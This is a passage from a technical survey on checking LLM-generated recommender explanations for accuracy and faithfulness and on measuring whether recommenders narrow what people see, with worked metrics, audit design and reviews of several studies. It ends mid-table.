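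*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct human evidence. The researchers used a film recommender that followed links in a knowledge graph, and they recorded its route to each film. A route might run from *Interstellar* through "drama" to *Dark Water*. An LLM wrote explanations from this route or from other information, and 216 people rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

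Explanations based on the real route scored lowest, at 3.12, and those the LLM wrote without the route or the user's history scored highest, at 3.63. For these, the LLM had only an instruction to increase transparency for a lay user, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

Two features of the study probably widened the difference. The explanations based on the route averaged about 28 words, and people generally gave longer texts higher ratings. Participants also judged recommendations for somebody else's viewing history, and might have spotted an invented favourite more easily in their own.

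A team that judges its recommender by how much people like the explanations could therefore replace it with a bestseller list, and the score might barely change. Oshchepkov and Tommasel warn of overpersuasion, but they also suggest that designers could use LLM explanations to justify the output of simple or opaque recommenders well. That is defensible only if the text doesn't present the justification as the cause of the recommendation. To compare two recommenders, a team should test them without explanations or with the same plain template, and measure explanation quality separately. It should also leave persuasiveness out of any overall explanation score, because an error is worse when it is persuasive.

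### Checking claims against the record

The first check is to split an explanation into separate claims and look each one up. Suppose the LLM writes: "You gave *Heat* five stars and enjoy careful planning, so you'll love this heist film in which a detective hunts the crew." It contains four factual claims:

- Ines gave *Heat* five stars. Her ratings confirm this.
- She enjoys careful planning. This is an inference from her history, and no record can settle it.
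- *Rififi* is a heist film. The catalogue confirms this.
- A detective hunts the crew. A full plot summary contradicts this.

The record supports two of the four claims, which gives a precision of 0.5. As with item profiles, a claim missing from the record may still be true, so the team should count contradicted claims separately.

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) used a similar method to test six systems on five categories of Amazon products. An LLM split the generated explanations into statements and judged whether a reference supported them. Average precision, the share of statements that were supported, ranged from 4 to 33 per cent. The same systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so a high score on that measure does not show that an explanation's details are correct.

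Those precision figures overstate the number of false claims, because the reference came from the user's own review. If a jumper is soft but the reviewer mentioned only its colour, "soft" counts as unsupported. The systems were also old by current standards, and the newest used Llama 2. A service should check its explanations against its catalogue and the user's history instead of against reviews.

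This check catches invented plots, wrong directors and films the user never watched. It cannot test whether her tastes led to the recommendation, as the word "so" in the example implies. It also misses explanations that are accurate but one-sided.

### Swapping the user

The second check is to replace Ines's profile with that of her neighbour Tom, who watches westerns, and generate a new explanation for recommending *Rififi*. If the text hardly changes, the original explanation was generic. If the LLM writes that Tom will love the film's outlaws and final showdown, the explanation depends on the profile, but the LLM can evidently justify the film to either of them.

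The team should then also give Tom's history to the ranker. If *Rififi* still comes first for him and for most other users, its position has little to do with any one person's taste, and an explanation that begins "because you love heists" is false, even if it describes Ines well. This test would have exposed the popularity list in the ExUM study immediately, whereas swapping only the profile in the explanation prompt would have made the list look well personalised.

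Swapping cannot show whether the claims about a user are true, because invented tastes can also differ between users. It changes everything about the user at once, so a change in the ranking shows that something in Ines's history mattered, but it may not be what the explanation mentions.

### Removing the cited reason

The third check tests whether the cited reason affects the ranking. If the explanation mentions *Heat*, the team deletes *Heat* from Ines's history, runs the ranker again and sees whether *Rififi* falls. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) similarly measures whether an item stays among the top recommendations after the system hides the history items that supposedly explain it. In its example, hiding the most important history items makes *The Lion King* drop sharply.

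A stricter version, in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022), also retrains the model without the cited item. If *Heat* is hidden only when the ranker runs, Ines's rating of it still influences the results through what the model learned in training. Retraining removes that influence too, but it takes far too much computation to do for every explanation.

Deleting any film may change the ranking, so the team also needs a comparison, such as deleting a film that Ines rated just as highly but that the explanation doesn't mention. Suppose that, over 100 explanations, deleting the cited film pushes the recommendation out of the top ten 60 times, and deleting the other film does so 20 times. The cited films then clearly matter more than the uncited ones. If both figures were 20, the explanations would be little better than guesses about what affected the ranking.

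To test a broad reason such as "you enjoy carefully planned heists", the team can remove the phrase from the written profile and, separately, remove all the heist films from the viewing history. If *Rififi* drops in the ranking only when the films are removed, the ranker is using the user's viewing history, not the phrase in the profile.

An explanation may still be right if the recommendation stays in place. Ines has rated many heist films, and *Inside Man* may be enough to keep *Rififi* first after *Heat* is removed, so the team should also try removing similar films together. An LLM re-ranker is sensitive to the order of its candidates, so the team also needs to repeat each test with the candidates shuffled. The check doesn't test facts about the film. If a written profile contains the false detective and the ranker relies on that detail, deleting it will lower the film's score, and the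 explanation will pass as faithful even though it is untrue.

A service can run the first check automatically on every explanation before anyone sees it, and the other two on a sample whenever the ranker or the prompt changes. If the cited reason fails the removal check, the simplest fix is to drop the causal claim. "*Rififi* is a heist film with a long, silent robbery" still helps Ines decide whether to watch it, without giving a reason for the recommendation.

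## Measuring whether exposure narrows

A service can explain every recommendation faithfully and still show Ines a smaller range of films each month. "Because you like heist films" might be true of all twenty titles in her row. To tell whether her range is shrinking, someone has to measure what the service shows her and what she picks, and compare both with a sensible baseline.

### Variety in one viewer's list

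Category entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over genres or other categories. If *p*(*c*) is the share of the list in category *c*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. Take ten films, two from each of five genres. Every share is 0.2 and contributes 0.322, for a total of 1.61. Now take six heist films, two Japanese dramas, a comedy and a documentary. The total is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.09. Raising e to the power of the entropy makes these figures easier to read, because it gives the number of equally common genres that would produce the same score. The first list scores 5 and the second about 3, although the second contains four genres.

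Entropy depends on the labels. If the catalogue files heists, police dramas and gangster films under "crime", Ines's list could lose two of the three without any change in its score. Monthly entropy also doesn't measure repetition between months. A service that showed her the same ten films every month would score 1.61 each time, so an auditor should also calculate entropy over everything the service showed her in a quarter.

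Average distance within a list, usually called intra-list distance, needs no categories. It takes the distance between the embeddings of every pair of items and averages them:

average distance = the sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs ÷ the number of pairs

Ten films make 45 pairs. The measure is very popular, but it and entropy can differ on which of two lists is more varied. Suppose the embedding is a single number, from 0 for fast films to 1 for slow ones. One list has two heist films at 0 and two Japanese dramas at 1. The other has a heist film at 0, a comedy at ⅓, a documentary at ⅔ and a Japanese drama at 1.

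| | Two heists, two dramas | Four genres |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Smallest distance | 0 | 0.33 |
| Category entropy | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The average favours the list with two pairs of near-copies, because four of its six pairs are as far apart as possible. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that a list can have the largest possible average distance and still contain duplicates. When they chose items from MovieLens and Amazon data to maximise the average, they often got similar or even identical ones. They conclude that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating variety as well as for increasing it. That seems a little harsh for a recommender that nobody has tuned to score well on it, but an auditor should never report it alone. (The small gain in variety that Sabouri and colleagues found with LLM summaries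 was on a measure of this kind.)

The smallest distance, which Ohsaka and Togashi call dispersion, has the opposite fault. A film and its sequel can bring it close to zero, no matter how varied the other eight films are.

Raw distances are also hard to interpret on their own. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, suggests dividing a list's score by the highest score that any list of the same length could reach. If the highest here is 0.67, the four-genre list scores 0.56 / 0.67 = 0.84. Logé takes the distances from the recommender's own behavioural embeddings. These change whenever the model retrains, so films could move closer together, lowering the score, even if nobody's list had changed. The same would happen with embeddings of item profiles if an LLM rewrote the profiles in stock phrases. An auditor therefore needs to use one fixed set of embeddings for the whole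 audit.

### Overlap and concentration across viewers

Jaccard overlap compares two viewers' lists:

overlap = items on both lists ÷ items on at least one list

Two ten-film lists that share two films contain eighteen different films between them, so the overlap is 2/18 = 0.11. If they share five, the overlap is 5/15 = 0.33, which sounds low for lists that have half their films in common. The auditor averages the overlap over all pairs of viewers, or over a large random sample of pairs.

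Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears on at least one viewer's list. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly exposure is spread over the items. If *s*(*i*) is the number of viewers who were shown item *i*, and the catalogue has *n* items with an average of *s̄* viewers each,

Gini = the sum of |*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)| over all ordered pairs ÷ (2*n*²*s̄*)

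Suppose a catalogue has five films and ten viewers get one recommendation each.

| Viewers per film | Coverage | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.4 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.6 |

In the second row, for instance, the differences add up to 40 and the divisor is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100. Coverage is the same in the first two rows, because one viewer is enough for a film to count. It also rises with the number of viewers, so a test group of 1,000 will usually cover less of the catalogue than a control group of 10,000 with the same recommender. A fair comparison therefore needs groups of the same size.

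Falling entropy or average distance is a sign of narrowing, rising overlap is a sign of homogenisation, and falling coverage and a rising Gini are signs of popularity concentration. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these measures except average distance. In its results, one recommender showed fewer different toys overall than its rivals but kept a greater variety of categories in each list.

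Some researchers prefer a single score. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place films on a line by genre and define the filter bubble effect as

variance of viewers' average positions ÷ average variance within each viewer's films

If Ines watches films at 0.1 and 0.3 and Tom watches films at 0.7 and 0.9, their averages are 0.2 and 0.8. The variance between the averages is 0.09, the variance within each person's films is 0.01, and the score is 9.

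Suppose both broaden their viewing, Ines to 0.0 and 0.4 and Tom to 0.6 and 1.0. The score falls to 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25. It would also be 2.25 (0.0225 / 0.01) if neither broadened and both drifted towards the middle, Ines to 0.25 and 0.45 and Tom to 0.55 and 0.75. An auditor who reports only the ratio can't tell wider tastes from more uniform ones. Anwar and colleagues report both parts of the ratio, and in their simulations recommenders that learned from past behaviour lowered the score almost entirely by making viewers more alike.

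### Compared with what?

Suppose the entropy of what Ines watches falls from 1.4 to 1.1 in six months. Whether the recommender narrowed her viewing depends on what would have happened without it. If entropy fell from 1.4 to 0.9 for similar viewers who had no recommendations, the recommender reduced the narrowing by 0.2. If their entropy stayed at 1.4, the recommender may have caused all of Ines's narrowing.

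Comparing people only with their own past can be misleading even when neither they nor the recommender has changed. In a student thesis on MovieLens data, Xu found that individuals' film viewing had become less diverse since 2017, mainly because the supply of new films had become less diverse.

Other baselines serve different purposes. Comparing a system with last year's recommender shows whether an upgrade narrowed exposure. Comparing it with a bestseller list shows what personalisation adds, but a bestseller list gives everyone the same films, so almost any personalised system will have less overlap between users. A random sample of the catalogue shows how varied a list could be if it ignored taste, and no useful recommender should match that variety.

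### Narrowing without recommendations

The best-known evidence that the baseline matters comes from MovieLens, which is a working recommendation site as well as a source of public data. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, used its records to ask whether the site narrowed what people saw and watched. The lab that runs it, GroupLens (2014), describes the method:

1. They dropped each user's first fifteen ratings, because MovieLens chooses those films itself to learn a newcomer's taste.
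2. They dropped the next three months, when people are often rating films they saw before joining.
3. They cut the remaining history into blocks of ten consecutive ratings.
4. They put users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks in a "Following" group, and those who had never taken any in an "Ignoring" group.
5. They measured the distance between films from descriptive tags, and compared each group's variety at the start and end of its history.

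The films that MovieLens recommended grew less varied over time, though Nguyen and colleagues call the narrowing slight. The films that people rated also grew less varied, but less so among people who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Those who followed them also gave their films higher ratings. According to Nguyen's later dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), people who followed recommendations also received more varied ones.

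Logé correctly cites the study's finding that recommenders show people a slightly narrowing set of items, but leaves out the comparison group.

The comparison has a serious weakness because users sorted themselves into the groups. People who follow recommendations may be more curious to begin with, and curiosity could keep their viewing broad whatever the site showed them. The Ignoring group also used MovieLens, so its members had a recommender too. Dropping the first three months made the data cleaner but hides any early narrowing. The study is good evidence that people's viewing can narrow even if they don't follow recommendations, but weaker evidence that recommendations slow the narrowing.

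*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers an explanation based on a simulation. In it, people find out how much they like an item only by trying it, which also tells them something about similar items.

Suppose four films form a circle, with a heist film between two other crime films and *Tokyo Story* opposite it. Ines expects a value of 0 from each. She watches the heist film and gets a value of 0.5. With a similarity setting of 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from each of the other crime films and 0.125 from *Tokyo Story*, so she picks another crime film next.

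If the heist film had been a disappointment at −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the crime films and −0.125 from *Tokyo Story*. She might still pick a crime film, because her uncertainty, measured as variance, has fallen from 1 to 0.75 for the crime films but only to 0.94 for *Tokyo Story*. A sufficiently cautious viewer prefers the film whose rating she can predict better, even if she expects to like it slightly less.

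The full simulation had 200 items, and each user chose 20 of them. For every combination of settings, Aridor and colleagues ran 100 populations of 100 users under three conditions. In the first, users had no recommendations. In the second, a recommender showed them how good each item was in general, and they combined this with their own beliefs. In the third, an "oracle" showed them exactly how much they would like each item.

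Without recommendations, each user's choices moved closer together over time. Recommendations reduced this, though users still stayed closer to familiar items than with the oracle. Recommendations also made the Jaccard overlap between users higher than in either of the other conditions, because everyone learned about the same good items. When similar items had unrelated values, users' choices ranged equally widely in all three conditions, since liking one heist film gave no reason to try another.

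Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommendations, those with less varied choices tended to be better off. Someone who loves the first thing they try stays near it, while someone who is repeatedly disappointed keeps trying different things. So finding that a user's range has narrowed doesn't by itself show that the user was harmed.

The simulation explains why people might narrow their choices on their own, but it provides little evidence about the feedback loop. Its recommender is given the general quality of every item at the start and never retrains on anyone's choices. It also gives advice about all 200 items, so it can't narrow anyone's choices by leaving items out.

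### What each kind of test can establish

An offline test runs a recommender on past data and examines the lists it would have shown. It takes few resources and can compare the entropy, overlap, coverage and Gini coefficient of two systems for the same people. It covers at most one turn of the feedback loop, because nobody sees the lists, so nobody's choices change and the recommender gets no new data to train on. Sabouri and colleagues found a fall in coverage in a test of this kind, but further turns of the loop could make that fall larger or smaller.

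Researchers can run the loop many times in a simulation and rerun it with the recommender switched off. The weak point is the simulated user. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, an LLM playing the user must choose one of five recommended products in each of fifteen rounds. It can't search, leave or hear about a product from a friend, which probably makes the loop stronger than it would be in real life. Yang and colleagues ran each set-up once and did not check the simulated choices against real ones, so they present the results as comparisons between recommenders rather than estimates of real narrowing.

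*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM users with the real users they simulated. Their judgements of films matched about 70 per cent of the time. The LLM users also rated films too generously, giving four or five stars to 78 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent for real users.

The study has a clever baseline, though. It runs each simulated user twice, once with instructions to explore and once with instructions to rely on the recommender, then divides the number of categories shown to the explorers by the number shown to the passive users. A ratio near 1 means that exploring doesn't show users more categories, so the system is limiting what they see, rather than their own tastes. A model called TiCoSeRec scored 1.24, but a recommender that picked at random scored 1.35, even though random picks can't respond to what users do.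 Perhaps explorers saw more categories because they looked through more pages. Later studies that use this ratio should count categories over the same number of items for both groups.

Only a randomised field trial can show what real people do. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports one on broader film recommendations. Random assignment to systems removes the problem of curious people choosing to follow recommendations. But an ordinary trial, which engineers call an A/B test, has a serious flaw for studying feedback loops.

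In an A/B test of two recommenders, both usually retrain on everyone's data. If the new one shows *Tokyo Story* to its half of the viewers and many of them like it, the old one learns this from the shared log and starts recommending the film too. The two halves grow more alike, and the trial understates the difference between the recommenders. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They found signs of it in a large trial that assigned whole countries to one of two recommenders. The new recommender promoted recent items. In the countries that kept the old one, people engaged more with those items if their country's viewing had previously overlapped more with that of the countries that got the new one.

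Brennan and colleagues argue that a trial should preserve the loop within each recommender and break the loop between them. They compare three ways of doing this:

- **Separate data.** Each recommender trains only on its own group. Both then have less to learn from, and the smaller group suffers more.
- **Separate clusters.** The trial assigns groups of similar users together, so that little useful information crosses over. This keeps more of the data, but only works well if the clusters are good.
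- **Separate users and items.** Each group also gets its own random part of the catalogue. This is a poor choice for measuring range, because it shrinks the range before the trial begins.

Another remedy is to keep the pooled data but give less weight to records that the other recommender was more likely to have produced (Si, 2023, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*). Brennan and colleagues point out that those probabilities may be difficult to estimate in practice.

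### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons to test whether written profiles or personalised explanations narrow what people see or watch on a service.

1. **Fix the measures first.** Choose the genre labels, the embeddings and the size of change that would matter, and keep them until the end. Measure exposure and consumption separately. For consumption, use blocks of ten items, as Nguyen and colleagues did, since a longer list can score higher on entropy simply because it has room for more genres.
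2. **Log what people didn't pick.** Record every list shown, in order, along with the candidates before re-ranking. If the candidates stay varied and the final lists don't, the fault is in the re-ranker. Also record the profile and explanation in use at the time, and whether each viewing came from a recommendation, a search or a link.
3. **Run the trial through several retrainings.** If the service retrains monthly, a thirty-day test covers about one turn of the loop. Six months, with a month of records beforehand, is a reasonable minimum, and the trial should go on longer if the groups are still moving apart.
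4. **Assign people at random to four groups of equal size.** Two groups get a ranker that uses written profiles and two get one that doesn't. Within each pair, one group sees personalised explanations and the other sees plain descriptions of about the same length.
5. **Add a fifth group of the same size with no personalised recommendations.** It shows how much people narrow by themselves. The service can leave everyone else out of the analysis.
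6. **Train each group's ranker only on that group's data.** The groups must be large, because written profiles help most where behaviour is scarce, and thin data would flatter them.

The personalised explanations should make no claim about the cause of the ranking, so that the same wording is true with either ranker.

Suppose the entropy of what people watch changes like this over six months (the figures are invented):

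| | Plain descriptions | Personalised explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker without profiles | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Ranker with profiles | −0.20 | −0.30 |

With plain descriptions, adding profiles to the ranker narrows exposure by 0.10. Personalised explanations narrow it by only 0.02 without profiles but by 0.10 with them, so the combination narrows exposure by 0.08 more than the sum of the two separate effects. A trial that compared only the old system with the complete new one would find that exposure narrowed by 0.20, but would not show which part to fix. If exposure in the fifth group narrowed by 0.15, the old system was slowing people's natural narrowing and the new one speeds it up.

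Overlap, coverage and Gini need more care because each has only one value per group. The auditor can recalculate them on many random samples of users to see how much they vary, but this leaves out the randomness in training each ranker.

The first month should be analysed separately because, until the rankers update, the two groups that share a type of ranker get recommendations from the same model, so any difference in what they pick must come from the explanations. If the service adjusts its rankings after every click, it should switch this off for that month. After the first retraining, the explanations also affect exposure, because the rankers have learned from the choices the explanations changed. A difference that appears at once and then stays level suggests that explanations sway choices but have little further effect through retraining, while one that grows with each retraining suggests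 that the feedback loop is amplifying it.

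## What studies found about narrowing, with and without LLMs

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated Last.fm users and found that a person's listening can become less varied over two years and still be more varied than it would have been without recommendations, although they interpreted this result more pessimistically.

### Two comparisons in one simulation

Researchers tested eight recommenders and had simulated users follow the recommendations 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each user over the artists or products in that user's history. The coefficient is 0 if someone has played every artist in their history equally often, and it rises as a larger share of plays goes to their favourites. It doesn't measure how many genres the artists cover.

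The average coefficient rose over the months at every adoption rate, so listening and purchases both became less even. But at the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied heavily on recommendations listened much more evenly than those who ignored them. On Amazon, the adoption rate made little difference, though with some recommenders a moderate rate made purchases slightly less even.

Barlacchi and colleagues treat the trend over time as the real finding and call the apparent gain from recommendations illusory. This seems backwards if the goal is to learn how a recommender affects people, because only the comparison with users who ignored the recommendations isolates that effect.

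The trend may also come partly from calculating the coefficient over a user's whole history. Suppose Ines alternates between her favourite band and bands she has never heard before, playing each new band only once. After four plays, her favourite has two plays and two other bands have one each, so the coefficient is 0.17. After forty, her favourite has 20 plays and twenty other bands have one each, so the coefficient is 0.45. It has risen even though her habits haven't changed and she has discovered twenty bands. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month would avoid this.

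The gain from recommendations also depends on an assumption about how simulated users choose for themselves. When they did so, 40 per cent of the candidates were their own favourites, 40 per cent were generally popular and only 20 per cent were unfamiliar. Real people who get tips from friends or the radio may explore more, in which case the recommender would add less.

The effects on popularity varied greatly between recommenders. With SpectralCF on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for sales across all products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent. ItemKNN, a much older method that recommends items people often consume together, sent more purchases to niche products. On Last.fm it also brought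 lesser-known artists new listeners, whereas SpectralCF mostly spread people's plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

### A field experiment at Spotify

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues tested personalisation on 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never streamed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed them a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. One group got podcasts that a neural network had picked from their music history and demographic details. The other got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The row looked the same in both groups.

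People with personalised rows streamed 28.9 per cent more podcasts. The variety of categories each person listened to, measured by entropy, was 11.5 per cent lower on average. For example, a drop of that size would take someone from the equivalent of three equally common categories to about 2.6. Variety across the whole group was 6.0 per cent higher. Individuals' listening was therefore narrower and differed more from person to person, which is the combination Pariser feared.

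The experiment provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations in advance and never updated them. The row also disappeared once someone had streamed or followed any podcast. The difference must therefore have come from which ten podcasts were recommended and from any listening habits that the first choice started. Streams from other parts of the app also changed, so the recommendations seem to have influenced what people looked for on their own. But the effects faded quickly when the experiment ended, so a lasting change in taste seems unlikely.

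Other field experiments had conflicting results. Holtz and colleagues describe one by Claussen and colleagues, in which personalisation reduced each user's variety, even in parts of a website that weren't personalised. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, introducing a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across users. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity may all have contributed to the conflict.

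The baselines may also matter. Spotify compared personalised lists with popular ones, whereas Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender. A personalised list could easily be narrower than a list of hits but no narrower than what people find by themselves. That would fit both experiments and the Last.fm simulation, but it is only a guess, since three or four studies of different products can't settle it.

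Observational data from Spotify point towards narrowing. According to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues found that people chose more varied music for themselves than algorithms chose for them, and that people whose listening became more varied did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations. Like the MovieLens users who ignored recommendations, these listeners chose their own group, so the recommendations may not explain the difference. Someone who has become curious about jazz, for example, may well stop relying on recommendations for that reason.

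### Range and political opinion

Narrowing the range of podcasts people hear differs from making their opinions more extreme, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They varied how politically slanted the recommended videos were, then asked participants about their views. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

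This kind of result is often cited as evidence against filter bubbles, but it is evidence against only one of their supposed consequences. The researchers decided how slanted the recommendations would be, so the experiments can't show whether YouTube's own system narrows what people see. Participants also watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments don't show what years of such videos might do. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain on a study of the social network X, an expert similarly distinguishes between changing the ideological mix of a feed, which often does little, and interventions aimed at animosity, which have a measurable effect.

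### Whether filter bubbles are real

People who think filter bubbles are real have a mechanism as well as the Spotify result. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, built a mathematical model of it. Each user has a score *s* for each category of item, and the recommender shows more items from categories with high scores. The user likes an item with probability

(1 + *s*)^β / ((1 + *s*)^β + (1 − *s*)^β)

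where β is the strength of the user's confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits existing preferences. Each item she likes raises the score of its category, and each one she dislikes lowers it.

Suppose Ines scores heist films at 0.5 and Japanese dramas at 0.1. If β is 1, she likes 75 per cent of the heist films she sees and 55 per cent of the dramas, and dislikes the rest. On average, a heist film then raises the heist score by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 of a step, and a drama raises the drama score by 0.1 of a step. The recommender then shows her more heist films, and the gap between the scores widens. If β is 2, the average gains are 0.8 and about 0.2 of a step, so the gap widens faster.

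Tang and colleagues prove that the category entropy of recommendations falls in this model, at least when users have no general tendency to be generous and their friends have no influence on the recommendations. In simulations that started with data from the review site Ciao, entropy also fell at every level of personalisation they compared, and ended lower when personalisation was stronger.

The proof shows how a bubble could form, but it is weak evidence that one does, because the model assumes that people never get bored. The more Ines likes heist films, the more likely she is to enjoy the next one, even if it is the fiftieth that month. A real viewer gets tired of them, and if her service detects this, it has a reason to show her something else.

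Sceptics like Bruns can reply that people narrow their choices without help from recommendations. MovieLens users did so even when they ignored recommendations, and Aridor and colleagues' simulated users did so with no recommender. Sceptics can also point out that Spotify's effect soon vanished and that a podcast app is a small part of anyone's life.

The two camps are often arguing about different claims. The field evidence supports the modest claim that a more personalised recommender, while it is running, can reduce the variety of what people choose compared with a less personalised one. It doesn't support Pariser's larger claim that each person ends up in a separate universe of information. A service that finds an 11.5 per cent fall in variety still has a problem to fix, even if the fall is too small to count as a bubble.

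### Recommenders that generate item codes

Conventional recommenders give every item a score and pick the highest. Generative recommenders, a newer kind, produce an item's code piece by piece, as a chatbot writes a sentence word by word. *Rififi* might have the code 14–3–201, where 14 covers crime films, 3 narrows this to heists and 201 identifies a small group of similar films. (In real systems, software learns the codes, and they rarely match such neat categories.) Because many items have codes that start with 14, a model that learns to favour 14 can favour a whole section of the catalogue at once.

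Yang and colleagues built a simulation called RecLoop to find out whether this makes narrowing better or worse. It compares two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. OneRec is itself built on a language model. The simulation ran on two sets of Amazon data, one with 4,905 users and 2,420 office products and the other with 19,412 users and 11,924 toys and games. Each of its fifteen rounds had the same steps:

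1. The recommender shows each user five products.
2. An LLM (Qwen3-8B) plays the user and picks one of them. It has a written profile of the user, based on their real purchases, and a record of their last five choices.
3. The recommender retrains on everybody's choices.
4. After every fifth round, the LLM also updates the user's profile.

The variety of categories in each user's list fell in every case except OneRec on the most detailed toy categories, where it stayed roughly 50 per cent above its starting level. Variety fell fastest at the start with SASRec and Mamba4Rec, and more slowly or unevenly with the generative recommenders.

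The table shows how alike users' lists were after the last round, and how concentrated exposure to toys was in the first and last rounds.

| | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first round | Gini for toys, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

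For lists of five, an overlap of 0.223 means that two users share about 1.8 products, and 0.064 means about 0.6. On office products, the generative recommenders kept users' lists more distinct. On toys, only TIGER did. OneRec's overlap on toys doubled to 0.103 by the fourth round and then fell, but it still finished as the highest of the four.

Generative recommenders did not prevent exposure from concentrating on popular items. On office products, all four systems ended with a Gini coefficient between 0.966 (OneRec) and 0.993 (SASRec), and even the lowest of these means a severe loss of choice. A catalogue of 2,420 products would have a coefficient of 0.966 if all the exposure went evenly to about 80 of them, and 0.993 if it went to about 17.

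On toys, TIGER had both the least overlap and the most concentration, and these results are compatible. Its coefficient of 0.970 is what it would have if it recommended about 360 toys equally often and no others. Two lists of five picked at random from 360 toys would have nothing in common about 93 per cent of the time. An auditor who compared only pairs of users might conclude that TIGER was serving individual tastes well, and miss that most of the catalogue was almost never recommended.

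#### Where the variety went

Generative recommenders work in codes, so Yang and colleagues could measure the narrowing at each code. For TIGER on office products, entropy fell by 53.6 per cent in the first code, 40.4 per cent in the second and 13.4 per cent in the third. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of its recommendations at the start and 87 per cent by the end. With the invented film codes, the service would still offer Ines a good mix of heist films but would seldom recommend anything whose first code wasn't 14. OneRec narrowed less, with entropy falling by 18.4, 18.9 and 13.4 per cent in the three codes.

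The way the codes are made also affected narrowing, but text-based codes were not consistently safer. Yang and colleagues compared codes based on product titles and descriptions with codes based on SASRec's behavioural embeddings. On office products, TIGER lost more of its finest distinctions with behavioural codes. The researchers suspect that these codes group popular products together, which strengthens the feedback loop from the start. For OneRec, the two kinds of code gave similar results on office products, while on toys the behavioural codes kept more variety at the finer levels.

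Larger models could still recommend more of the catalogue. On toys, the version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was still using 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 possible values for the three codes after fifteen rounds, compared with 63, 119 and 70 for the version with 0.5 billion. The differences were smaller on office products. Three billion parameters is also small for a language model, so it is unclear whether the benefit continues at larger sizes.

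Size also complicates the main comparison. OneRec is an LLM, and SASRec is a far smaller model trained only on purchase data. If OneRec does better, the reason might be its item codes, its size or its earlier training on text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the causes.

#### What the simulated users can't show

The simulated users have to buy something from every list of five, so the next round of training treats their choice as a sign of interest even when none of the items suited them well.

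One LLM, Qwen3-8B, also simulates all the users. If it favours well-known brands, so will thousands of simulated users, and some of the growing overlap would come from the LLM. The four recommenders are tested on the same users, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute figures. But each was run only once, so the smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

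RecLoop uses written profiles only to tell the LLM how to play each user. None of the four recommenders takes them as input, so the experiment can't show whether giving profiles to a recommender narrows exposure. The profiles could also cause narrowing in the simulation itself, because they can leave out a user's lesser interests. If Tom likes mostly rock and some jazz, but his profile mentions only rock, the simulated Tom will choose rock whenever he can, and the recommender will learn that he has no interest in jazz.

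### LLMs that recommend directly

A service can also ask an LLM for suggestions directly, without a separate recommender. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of things each user liked, asked for fifty recommendations, and evaluated the first ten. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

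The researchers use "diversity" to mean how much of the catalogue appears across all users' lists and how evenly. This measures popularity concentration rather than narrowing. The table compares GPT-4 with their most accurate collaborative filtering method. Popularity is the average number of past interactions per recommended item.

| | Films | Music | Books |
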